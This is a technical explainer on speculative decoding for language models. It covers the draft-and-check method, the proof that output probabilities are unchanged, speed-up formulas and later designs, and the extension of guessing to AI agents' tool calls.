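# Speculative decoding and its extension from tokens to the actions of AI agents

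## How a language model writes text and how an agent acts

Speculative decoding makes a large language model write faster without changing what it writes. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few pieces of text. The target model, the large model whose output the user wants, then checks all the guesses at once. It keeps the guesses before the first one that fails, replaces that one and discards the rest. Two groups developed the method independently. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) at Google Research described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

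Since 2024, researchers have applied the same draft-and-check idea to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use software tools such as a search engine or a command line. In this version, the system guesses a whole step of work, such as the next search query or command. Both versions depend on which parts of the process take the most time when a model writes text and when an agent works.

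### One token per run

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each run of the model takes in the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a process called decoding, the software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run depends on the token chosen after the previous run, so writing K tokens takes K runs, one after another.

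A language model can process all the tokens of a user's prompt together in a single run, called prefill, because they already exist. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, so one run over many given tokens predicts the next token at every position. If a second model guesses five tokens, the first can therefore compute the probability it assigns to each of them in one run.

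While it processes a token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. Servers keep these in memory as the KV cache, so each decoding run processes only one new token instead of the whole text.

Why does a run for one token cost nearly as much as a run for many? The answer lies in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its arithmetic units. Every run has to move all the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and the KV cache across that link, however few tokens it handles. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the resulting lower bound on the time per run when a server handles few requests at once:

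$$T_{\text{run}} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{size of the KV caches} + \text{size of the weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

When the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 runs on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, its weights occupy 26 GB and the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens occupies another 6.7 GB. The eight chips together move about 6.5 TB per second, so a run takes at least 5 milliseconds. The multiplications for one token require roughly 26 billion operations, which the chips can do in 0.016 milliseconds at 1,600 trillion operations per second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of the run.

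Speculative decoding uses that idle capacity. On these chips, the arithmetic for about 240 tokens can be done in the time it takes to load the weights. A timing test in the same chapter shows the time per run rising very slowly up to about 240 tokens and then in proportion to the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues make the same case for Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, which needed 14.1 milliseconds per token on 16 chips. They argue that scoring a few extra tokens still means reading the weights and the cache only once, and that the chips exchange only slightly more data with one another.

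A long prompt exceeds the 240 tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the model reads it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe prefill as compute-bound and decoding as memory-bound. Prefill is still far faster per token. On the eight chips above, reading 8,000 tokens takes a fraction of a second at best, while writing 8,000 takes more than half a minute.

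Spare arithmetic capacity is not always available, because operators can use it to serve many users in one run. This raises total tokens per second but makes each user wait longer. Speculation is therefore most useful when a server handles few requests at once and response time matters.

### Choosing among the probabilities

Each run of the model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software then has to choose one. Suppose the text so far is "The tests" and only three tokens can follow: "passed" with probability 0.6, "failed" with 0.3 and "hung" with 0.1. Sampling means choosing a token at random according to these probabilities. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "passed" if it is below 0.6, "failed" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "hung" otherwise.

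Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 it squares them, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46 and rescale to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

| Temperature | "passed" | "failed" | "hung" |
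|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| towards 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Leviathan and colleagues treat it as sampling from a distribution in which every other token has probability zero, so a single method covers both greedy decoding and sampling at higher temperatures.

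The claim that a speed-up leaves the output unchanged means different things under greedy decoding and sampling. Under greedy decoding, it can mean that the text is the same, token for token. Under sampling, two runs of the same model can give different texts, so a faster method can at most keep the probability of every text the same. Chen and colleagues point out that even under greedy decoding, a rounding difference between two ways of doing the same arithmetic can change one token, after which the two texts may diverge widely.

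### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that connects the model to tools. The harness sends the model a prompt with the task, a list of available tools and the history so far. The model usually writes some reasoning and then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives the example of a command that prints the project's README file. The harness adds the file's text to the prompt, and the model then chooses its next step. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that fixing a bug this way takes dozens of round trips between the model and its tools.

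The tool call is an action, its result is an observation, and the full sequence of actions and observations for one task is a trajectory. One pass through the loop is a turn. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse the KV cache and prefill only what the last turn added.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave this loop of thought, action and observation its standard form. They write the context at step t as

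$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

with observations o and actions a, and they describe the agent as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a probability distribution over the next action given everything so far. A thought counts as an action too, but one that leaves the world alone: it only lengthens the context.

An agent's sequence of actions and observations closely resembles decoding, since each item has a probability distribution that depends on all the earlier ones. This similarity suggests extending speculative decoding to agents. But every second item is an observation, which comes from outside the model, so even a very good language model cannot guarantee what a search engine will return. Actions are also subject to the randomness of sampling, because the model writes them token by token. At a temperature above zero, the same agent in the same situation may search for different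 phrases on different runs.

The loop is slow because its parts wait for each other. The tool cannot start until the model has written the last argument of the call, and the model cannot continue until the result arrives. When each turn makes one call, the running time is simply a sum over turns:

$$T = \sum_i \big(T_{\text{model}}(i) + T_{\text{tool}}(i)\big)$$

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, timed an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The tools took 8.92 seconds per turn on average, or 36.6% of the time, which puts the average turn at about 24.4 seconds. With prefill and overheads placed at the start, their shares work out as follows:

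| Seconds into the turn | What is happening |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | Prefill of the new material, and overheads |
| 1.5 to 14.8 | The model writes its reasoning |
| 14.8 to 15.5 | The model writes the tool call |
| 15.5 to 24.4 | The tool runs and the model waits |

The model spends nearly all its time on reasoning. Writing the tool call, the only part of the output that the tool receives, takes well under a second. Similarly, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports that reasoning made up 86% of the tokens the agent wrote in eight customer-service episodes.

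An average turn may not be representative, though, because tool waits vary widely. The median wait on BrowseComp was 1.19 seconds, while the slowest 5% of waits lasted 70 seconds or more. The split between model time and tool time also depends on the kind of work. Model time made up 71–98% of the total across the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), but running experiments took 90% of the time in one application in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026).

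One remedy is to have the model request several tools in the same turn and run them in parallel, but this has limited benefit. Bai and colleagues report that only 15–25% of tool calls can run in parallel with the call before them on two common benchmarks, GAIA (questions for general assistants) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects). The other calls either depend on an earlier result or have not yet been written by the model, so starting one early means guessing what it will be.

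### Speculative execution

Processor designers faced this kind of wait long ago. Programs contain branches, points where a value, such as an account balance, determines which instruction comes next. When that value has yet to arrive from slow memory, a modern processor predicts which way the branch will go, typically from how it went in the past, and starts executing the instructions on that side instead of waiting. It keeps the results separate from the state that the program can see. If the prediction was right, the processor commits the results, meaning it makes them part of the visible state in the order the program prescribes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards them and executes the other side.

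This is called speculative execution. The processor starts work that may be needed, keeps it if it was, and discards it if not. The program computes the same result in either case, but a wrong guess wastes some work and causes a short delay. The scheme is worthwhile only if guesses are right often enough to make up for this, and it is correct only if the processor can completely undo the work done on a wrong path. Leviathan and colleagues took the name and logic of their method from speculative execution and extended it to work that is needed only with some probability, as happens when a model samples the next token of a text.

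### The most that hiding time can save

Speculation of this kind does not make the slow part any faster. It hides the slow part behind other work that has to happen anyway. That puts a ceiling on the gain, which takes one line to derive. Let a task take time T and let speculation hide a share f of it completely. The rest, (1 − f)T, still has to pass, so the speed-up is at most

$$S_{\max} = \frac{T}{(1-f)\,T} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

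For tool time, f is the share of the run that the agent spends waiting for tools. Bai and colleagues measured 16% on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which they simulated the tools' delays. At that share, a 100-second run can shrink to 84 seconds at best, which is 1.19 times as fast. At BrowseComp's 37%, it can shrink to 63 seconds, or 1.59 times as fast. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, found a coding task that spent 74% of its time in tools, so a 100-second run could shrink to 26 seconds at best, or 3.85 times as fast.

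An agent reaches the ceiling only if every guess is correct, comes early enough, and adds no overhead. On BrowseComp, Bai and colleagues' system hid an average of only 1.03 seconds of tool time, even on turns where it guessed correctly and used the guess. Many tool calls finished too quickly for a guess to help, and a few very long calls accounted for most of the waiting.

Reaching the maximum speed-up of 3.85 also requires tool calls from different turns to run at the same time, so the system has to guess several steps ahead. If tool calls ran one after another, they would still take 74 seconds in total, even if the model did all its work in the meantime, and the speed-up could not exceed 100/74, or 1.35.

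The same formula applies to the model's share of the time. If token-level speculative decoding doubled the writing speed in the BrowseComp turn above, writing would take 7 seconds instead of 13.9, and the whole turn would take 17.4 seconds instead of 24.4, a speed-up of 1.4. Tools would then account for 51% of the turn instead of 37%. As models write faster, tools take up a larger share of an agent's time, so guessing actions can give a larger speed-up.

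Guessed actions, however, are harder to check and discard than guessed tokens. The target model can check several drafted tokens in one run that takes about as long as writing a single token, and the server discards a rejected token by deleting its entry from the KV cache. To check a guessed action, the target model ordinarily has to write its reasoning and its call in full, which takes most of the time that speculation was meant to save. By then the guessed action may have overwritten a file or sent an email.

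## Speculative decoding: a small model guesses tokens and a large model checks them

One run of the target model can score several drafted tokens, but the software needs a rule for which ones to keep. A rule that is too strict discards good guesses and saves little time, while one that is too loose keeps text the target model would not have written. In a series of papers between 2018 and 2023, researchers developed a rule that avoids both problems.

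### Origins

Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, described the draft-and-check loop for greedy decoding. They added small output layers to a transformer so that each run predicts the next token and also guesses several tokens after it. The next run scores these guesses, and the software keeps them until one differs from the model's top choice. When they kept the original weights fixed and trained the new layers on ordinary translations, the highest average was 1.76 tokens per run in English–German translation. Retraining the whole model on translations written by another model raised this to 4.95 but slightly reduced translation quality.

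Xia, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Speculative Decoding*, moved the guessing into a separate model, which they trained to imitate the target. Their system, SpecDec, drafts up to 25 tokens at once and translated about five times as fast as the usual decoding method. Part of that speed came from a looser check, which accepts a drafted token if it is among the target's three most probable tokens and not much less probable than the top one. Translation quality held up, but the translations no longer matched the target's greedy translations exactly. Compared with those, they scored 86.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which identical texts score 100.

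These methods started from greedy decoding and offered no guarantee for sampling. Leviathan and colleagues provided one in 2022, and Chen and colleagues did so a few months later. Both groups found the same check, which works at any temperature and leaves the probability of every possible text unchanged. They also showed that an ordinary small language model can draft the tokens without any change to the target model.

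Below, p is the target model's probability distribution and q is the draft model's, as in Leviathan and colleagues' paper. Chen and colleagues swap the two letters, as does *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field.

### One round, step by step

The method works in rounds. In each round, the draft model proposes g tokens, and the target model runs once.

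1. The draft model writes g tokens in the ordinary way, one run per token. The software stores the distribution q from which it drew each token.
2. The target model reads the text so far and all g drafted tokens in a single run. This gives g + 1 distributions: one for each drafted position and one for the position after the last draft.
3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. For each token x, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps x if the number is below p(x)/q(x). A token that the target rates at least as probable as the draft model did always passes.
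4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution p′, which contains only the probability that the draft model underestimated. Let u(x) be the amount by which p(x) exceeds q(x), or zero if it does not. Then

$$p'(x) = \frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y} u(y)}$$

5. If all g tokens pass, the software draws one extra token from the target's last distribution. This bonus token costs nothing, because the run has already computed its probabilities.

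Suppose the text so far is "The tests" and the draft model proposes five tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | passed | on | the | first | run |
| Check | keep | keep | keep | reject | discard |
| New text | passed | on | the | second | |

The target has run once, and the text has grown by four tokens. The software drops "run" without testing it, because the target computed that token's probability assuming that "first" came before it. The next round starts from "The tests passed on the second".

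Every round adds at least one token, because the target supplies a replacement even if it rejects the first guess. The target therefore never runs more often than in ordinary decoding. At best, a round adds g + 1 tokens. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a target with 97 million parameters produced a 38-token sentence in nine runs, using guesses from a draft model with 6 million parameters.

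### Why the output distribution does not change

In the three-token example from the previous section, the target model gives "passed", "failed" and "hung" the probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Here the draft model gives them q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is too low for "passed" and too high for the other two.

| Token | p | q | Chance of passing the check | Drafted and kept | Added as replacement | Total |
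|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "passed" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "failed" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "hung" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

In 1,000 attempts, the draft model proposes "passed" 400 times, "failed" 400 times and "hung" 200 times. The check keeps every "passed", 300 of the "failed" and 100 of the "hung". It rejects the other 200 proposals, so the acceptance rate is 0.8. The draft model underestimated only "passed", so the adjusted distribution gives it probability 1 and all 200 replacements are "passed". The totals are 600 "passed", 300 "failed" and 100 "hung", which exactly match the target's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

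The general proof follows the columns of the table. The chance that the draft model proposes x and the check keeps it is

$$q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x))$$

Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate at this position, β = Σ min(p(x), q(x)). The check rejects with probability 1 − β. The sum in the denominator of p′ also equals 1 − β, because u(x) is the same as p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), and the p's add up to one. The chance of a rejection followed by the replacement x is therefore

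$$(1-\beta)\cdot\frac{u(x)}{1-\beta} = u(x) = p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$$

The token x can appear only in these two ways, and their probabilities add up to p(x).

The result for a single position extends to a whole text, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. In speculative decoding, every token is a kept draft, a replacement or a bonus token. The argument above covers kept drafts and replacements, and the software draws bonus tokens from p directly. Each token therefore has the correct probability given the text before it, so the whole text has the correct probability too.

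The proof holds for any q, so a poor draft model lowers the acceptance rate and wastes time but cannot change the distribution of the output. The proof does require the check to use the distribution that the drafted token really came from. If the draft model computes q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) but the software always proposes "passed", a check that still divides by 0.4 accepts every time, and the output is "passed" in 100% of cases instead of 60%. The right q for a draft that always proposes "passed" is (1, 0, 0). The check then accepts with probability 0.6, the replacement is "failed" three times out of four and "hung" otherwise, and the output distribution is correct again. Giving the proposed token a probability of 1 also works for drafts that involve no probabilities, such as those from a program that copies a phrase from earlier in the text.

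Under greedy decoding, the target model puts all its probability on its top token. If the draft model proposes that token, the ratio p/q is at least 1 and the check accepts it. If the draft model proposes any other token, the ratio is 0, and the check rejects it and replaces it with the target's top token. The rule reduces to token matching, as in the method of Stern and colleagues, and the output is exactly what the target would generate alone.

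### Why plain matching is not enough for sampling

Token matching would also be lossless with sampling. The software could draw a token from the target's distribution and keep the draft token only if the two matched, so the output would always be the target's own draw. But two random draws often differ even when the models assign the same probabilities. In the example above, they match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38, less than half the 0.8 that the sampling check achieves.

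*Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024) gives an extreme example in which both models choose uniformly among the numbers from 1 to 100. Exact matching accepts one guess in a hundred, although the models are identical and the software could safely accept every guess. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) proves more generally that when a model drafts for itself, exact matching accepts less often than the sampling check unless the model is certain of the next token. This weakness also matters for agents, since some agent systems accept a drafted action only if it equals the target model's.

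No rule for a single drafted token can accept more often than the sampling check without changing the output distribution. The software keeps a token x only if the draft model proposes it, which happens with probability q(x), and the final output is x, which must happen with probability p(x). The chance of both cannot exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, and the sampling check reaches that limit for every token. Rejection sampling, the textbook method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another, accepts less often. It accepts x with probability p(x)/q(x) divided by the largest value of that ratio, which is 1.5 in the example, so it accepts only 67% of drafts. *SpecTr* (2023) extends the search for the best rule to several candidates for the same position, using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible.

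### How much time a round saves

Let a be the average acceptance rate, and assume that each drafted token passes with probability a regardless of the others. A round produces more than k tokens exactly when the first k drafts all pass, which has probability aᵏ. This holds for every k from 0 to g. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of tokens per round:

$$E = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^g = \frac{1 - a^{g+1}}{1 - a}$$

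The time per round depends on the cost of drafting. Let c be the time for one run of the draft model divided by the time for one run of the target. A round contains g draft runs and one target run, so it takes gc + 1 times as long as a single target run. Ordinary decoding produces one token per target run. The speed-up is therefore

$$S = \frac{1 - a^{g+1}}{(1-a)(gc + 1)}$$

With a = 0.8 and g = 5, the expected number of tokens per round is (1 − 0.262)/0.2 = 3.69. If drafting takes no time, the text appears 3.69 times as fast. If a draft run takes 5% as long as a target run, the five drafts add 25% to the round, and the speed-up falls to 3.69/1.25 = 2.95.

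Speculative decoding saves time but requires more arithmetic. In each round the target processes g + 1 positions, here six, to produce 3.69 tokens, so it does 6/3.69 = 1.63 times as much arithmetic as ordinary decoding, not counting the draft model's work. However, the target reads less from memory, because it loads its weights once per round rather than once per token.

Longer drafts soon stop paying. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the formulas give:

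| Drafted tokens (g) | Speed-up at c = 0 | Speed-up at c = 0.05 | Target's arithmetic, relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 3.09 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 2.48 | 4.24 |

Even if drafting took no time and drafts could be any length, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5 here, because the large model rejects one drafted token in five on average. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as running the large model once, drafts of eight tokens are fastest. Drafts of five tokens are only slightly slower and need much less arithmetic.

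With a single drafted token, the speed-up simplifies to (1 + a)/(1 + c), so speculation makes the system faster when a is greater than c. If the draft model's guesses pass 30% of the time but each one takes 40% as long as a target run, drafting makes the system slower at every draft length.

These figures are approximate because the formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that running the target over g + 1 positions takes no longer than running it over one, which is true only while the chip has spare computing capacity. The second is that every token is equally easy to guess, whereas real text alternates between easy and hard stretches. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that a system that knew in advance how many guesses would pass could be up to about 60% faster than one with a fixed g. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) derives an upper bound on the speed-up from the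 entropy of the target's distribution, which measures how unpredictable its next token is, and from the number of tokens the hardware can process in parallel.

### The first experiments

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, running on one TPU v4 chip and handling one request at a time. They used smaller T5 models as drafts and compared the speed with that of T5X, Google's optimised implementation. With the smallest draft model, English–German translation ran 3.4 times as fast under greedy decoding and 2.6 times as fast under sampling at temperature 1. News summarisation ran 3.1 and 2.3 times as fast, respectively.

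The choice of draft model mattered more than the quality of its guesses alone would suggest. For translation under greedy decoding, with seven drafted tokens per round, the results were:

| Draft model | Parameters | Acceptance rate | Draft cost c | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| T5-base | 250 million | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
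| T5-large | 800 million | 0.82 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The largest draft model guessed most accurately but saved the least time. The formula predicts its speed poorly. Leviathan and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how well they had optimised the two programs and to the assumption that draft tokens are accepted independently of one another.

At the other extreme, Leviathan and colleagues tested a bigram model, a table of how often one token follows another, which takes almost no compute to run. On the translation task, the large model accepted 20% of the table's guesses. With three drafted tokens per round, the formula gives a speed-up of (1 − 0.2⁴)/0.8 ≈ 1.25. They calculated this figure and did not time it, but it shows that even a very simple draft model can be of some use. On ordinary English text, a smaller target model with 97 million parameters accepted only 5% of the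 guesses from the same kind of table.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, which took 14.1 milliseconds per token on 16 chips. A 7-billion-parameter draft model was fastest on only four chips, where it took 5 milliseconds per token, about a third of Chinchilla's time. It was slower on all 16 because the chips spent more time exchanging data, and running it on four would have left the other 12 idle during drafting. Chen and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model with wide layers but only eight of them, compared with Chinchilla's 80. It took 1.8 milliseconds per token on the same 16 chips, which makes c about 0.13.

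With four drafted tokens per round, Chinchilla wrote summaries 1.92 times as fast under sampling and code 2.46 times as fast, with about the same benchmark scores. A round of four drafts and one target run takes at least 4 × 1.8 + 14.1 = 21.3 milliseconds, so the measured times imply about 2.8 tokens per round for summaries and 3.7 for code. By the formula for E, these correspond to acceptance rates of roughly 0.71 and 0.85. Chen and colleagues suggest that code is easier to guess because it contains many stock phrases, such as the opening line of a loop. On code, the system was faster than Chinchilla could have been writing one token at a time, even if each token took only as long as loading the model's weights from memory.

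They also found that drafting more tokens per round makes the time to generate a whole text vary more from one text to the next. This variation doesn't show up in averages, but it is a problem for a service that promises a maximum delay.

These speeds are from the method's first year. Google has since used it in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026) reports up to five times the speed of ordinary decoding with a later design, although gains can shrink or disappear on a busy server.

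### What rounding does to the guarantee

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. Scores computed for five tokens at once can therefore differ in the last digits from scores computed one token at a time, which is enough to change which token ranks first when the top two are almost tied.

*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) measured how often this happens with a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, under greedy decoding in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that sacrifices precision for speed. Checking four tokens per run instead of one changed 90 of 150 outputs, each 128 tokens long. Every first difference occurred where the top two tokens had close scores. *FACT* (2026) compared single tokens after identical text and found that 128 of 12,800 choices (1%) differed in bfloat16. About 92% of these were exact ties. The two results are consistent, because a 1% chance of a difference at each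 token would change about 72% of 128-token texts if the differences were independent.

Higher precision largely removes the problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, *FACT* found agreement at all 52,224 positions. Another remedy is to make every run the same size. *Vega-Fafnir* obtained identical text with and without drafts on all 100 prompts this way, while using only 0.75 target runs per token.

A changed text is not necessarily worse. *Vega-Fafnir* also found that one-token runs come no closer to the 32-bit result than longer runs do, so there is no reason to treat ordinary decoding as the correct version. Under sampling, rounding should shift probabilities only slightly. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) compared about 9,200 tokens that a model sampled alone with about as many from speculative decoding on consumer hardware, and found no detectable difference between the two distributions. For tokens,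 then, "lossless" means that speculative decoding keeps the same probabilities up to rounding. Under greedy decoding, it means the same text except where rounding reverses a near-tie.

### What the guarantee requires

The sampling check needs p(x) and q(x) to compute their ratio, and the full distributions to draw a replacement after a rejection. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet often return only text. *RLM-Cascade* (2026) notes that such services do not meet the method's conditions, which also include a shared vocabulary, and instead has the large model write a verdict on the small model's whole response. That works with any pair of models but gives up the per-token probabilities the proof depends on. Greedy decoding needs only the target's top token at each position. Different vocabularies are less of an obstacle since the 2025 paper on heterogeneous vocabularies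 proved that several methods for bridging them are lossless.

Both models must also condition on the same prefix, or the ratio p(x)/q(x) is meaningless. One rejection therefore invalidates every later draft token in the round, because those tokens were drafted from a prefix that included the rejected one. *Make Every Draft Count* (2026) describes the same dependence inside the draft model, whose internal state after a rejected token was computed with that token included.

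Finally, the system must be able to discard a rejected token completely and with almost no extra work. In a transformer, the server only has to move a pointer in the KV cache back to the end of the accepted text (*ReplaySSM*, 2026). Some newer designs, including state-space models and linear-attention models, keep no separate entry for each token. They compress the whole text so far into a fixed-size state that each new token overwrites, so rejected drafts would "pollute" it (*SpecLA*, 2026). A server can save a copy of the state after each drafted token and restore the right one, but the copying uses the same memory bandwidth that speculation is supposed to relieve. *ReplaySSM* finds that conventional speculative decoding therefore gives state-space models little speed-up when a server handles many requests at once.

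None of these requirements is specific to text. Leviathan and colleagues made this point in their original paper, which describes two slow steps, f and g, where f produces a probability distribution and g takes a sample from it as input. A fast approximation of f can guess the sample so that g starts before f finishes, and the sampling check then decides whether to keep the result. Their example is reinforcement learning, where f is a large model that produces a distribution over actions and g is a simulation of the world, whose steps are as easy to discard as tokens.

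## Speculative decoding in service: later designs, measured gains and failures

In the speed-up formula, the draft model's effect depends on how often its guesses pass and how long it takes to make them. Most work since 2023 has tried to improve one or the other. Other researchers have measured how the method performs on a busy server or inside an agent, rather than in tests that handle one request at a time.

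### Better drafts

A separate draft model works best when the target is very large. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?*, tested several designs in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A 1-billion-parameter draft model took about 12.5% as long per run as its 70-billion-parameter target, while a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model took about 37.5% as long as its 8-billion-parameter target. The smaller pair had a higher acceptance rate on school mathematics problems (81% against 75%), but with three drafted tokens per round, the formula gives it a speed-up of only 1.4, compared with 2.0 for the larger pair.

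Medusa avoids the second model. It adds small output layers, called heads, to the target, much as Stern and colleagues did in 2018. Each head uses the numbers that the target's last layer produces for the latest token to predict the token at a different future position. The heads make their predictions at the same time and independently of one another. If a sentence could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", two heads may together produce "New Angeles".

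EAGLE fixes this with a small network that also reads the target's internal numbers but guesses tokens one after another, so each guess depends on the previous one. EAGLE-3 takes input from several of the target's layers instead of only the last. In the vLLM tests, drafting with these networks took 12–20% of the running time when the server handled one request at a time.

Some developers train such heads together with the model, a method they call multi-token prediction. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes its use in an online data agent for merchants at Alibaba, which runs on the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B. The quality of these heads varies. The published weights of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, contain only one head, which the software reuses for every position. On a set of science questions, the target accepted 92% of first guesses, 68% of second and 38% of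 third.

The fastest way to draft tokens is to copy them from earlier text, which takes almost no time. The software searches the prompt and output for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them there. This works well for code editing, where much of the output repeats the input. On the editing requests with the most overlap, copying three tokens per round gave up to 53% more speed-up than the EAGLE designs, and copying five gave up to 100% more. On most other tasks, copying was the weakest method.

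Copying fails when the text contains no match or the wrong one. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) report in *LogitSpec* that a standard copying method finds no match in more than 30% of steps. Their example of a wrong match uses the question "What is the area of the triangle?" If the answer begins with "the", the method may copy "triangle" when the right word is "area". They also found that the probabilities the target computes for the next token can help predict the one after it. In over half of all steps, that later token was among the 60 ranked highest for the next position. Their method uses these candidates as well when searching for matches, and reached speed-ups of up to 2.61 times.

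A tree of guesses covers several possible continuations. The target model reads all the branches in a single run, and a mask keeps each branch from influencing the others. In tests on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, a tree of 21 guesses yielded 2.92 tokens per round, while a single chain of three guesses yielded 2.25. With one request at a time, the speed-up rose from 1.65 with the chain to 1.85 with the tree. The target had to check 18 more tokens per round to gain 0.67 of a token, which is worthwhile only when the chip has spare capacity.

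Diffusion drafters generate all the tokens in a draft in one pass. DFlash (2026) does this by filling in a row of blank positions, using activations from several layers of the target model for all the text so far. A draft of 16 tokens therefore takes about as long as a draft of two. D-PACE uses the same design with a different training objective.

### Drafting while the target checks

In all these designs, the draft model still waits for the target to finish checking, and the target then waits for the next draft. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar and colleagues removed the second wait by putting the draft model on its own chip, where it prepares the next draft while the target is still checking the current one.

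The difficulty is that the next draft depends on how many tokens pass the check and which token the target adds after them. With five drafted tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 768,000 possible results. The draft model writes and stores a continuation for each of the most likely ones. It prepares fewer alternatives for later positions, because the check is less likely to get that far. Kumar and colleagues predicted the added token correctly up to 90% of the time.

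If the actual result is among those prepared, the next draft is ready immediately. Otherwise, the system drafts in the ordinary way. The target model still checks every draft by the usual rule, so the output distribution does not change.

The gain depends on how many requests share each run, because one missing draft holds up the whole group. Let p be the chance that a request's draft is ready, b the number of requests, and d the drafting time divided by the time of a target run. If the system falls back on the same draft model after a miss, the average round takes

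$$p^b \max(1, d) + (1 - p^b)(1 + d)$$

target runs. With p = 0.85 and d = 0.25, a round takes 1.04 target runs for one request and 1.23 for 16 requests. Ordinary speculative decoding needs 1.25, so at 16 requests almost nothing is left of the advantage. For large groups, Kumar and colleagues replaced the fallback with random tokens, which are almost always wrong but take no time to produce. This kept their system about 20% faster than ordinary speculative decoding.

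Diffusion draft models did not fit this scheme at first, because they need internal values that the target model has not finished computing. *Parallel-Parallel Speculative Decoding* (Hersche, Mc Auliffe and colleagues, 2026) solves this with PaPaSpec, a system in which each layer of the draft model reads only target layers that are already complete. Since drafting no longer delays anything, PaPaSpec also uses the spare time to run some draft layers several times, which improves the guesses.

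### Current speed-ups

The following results are for greedy decoding with one request at a time on Nvidia H100 chips. Each is an average over several sets of mathematics, coding and chat tasks.

| Method | Target model | Chips | Speed-up over ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative speculative decoding | Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | almost 5 |
| DFlash | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 4.55 |
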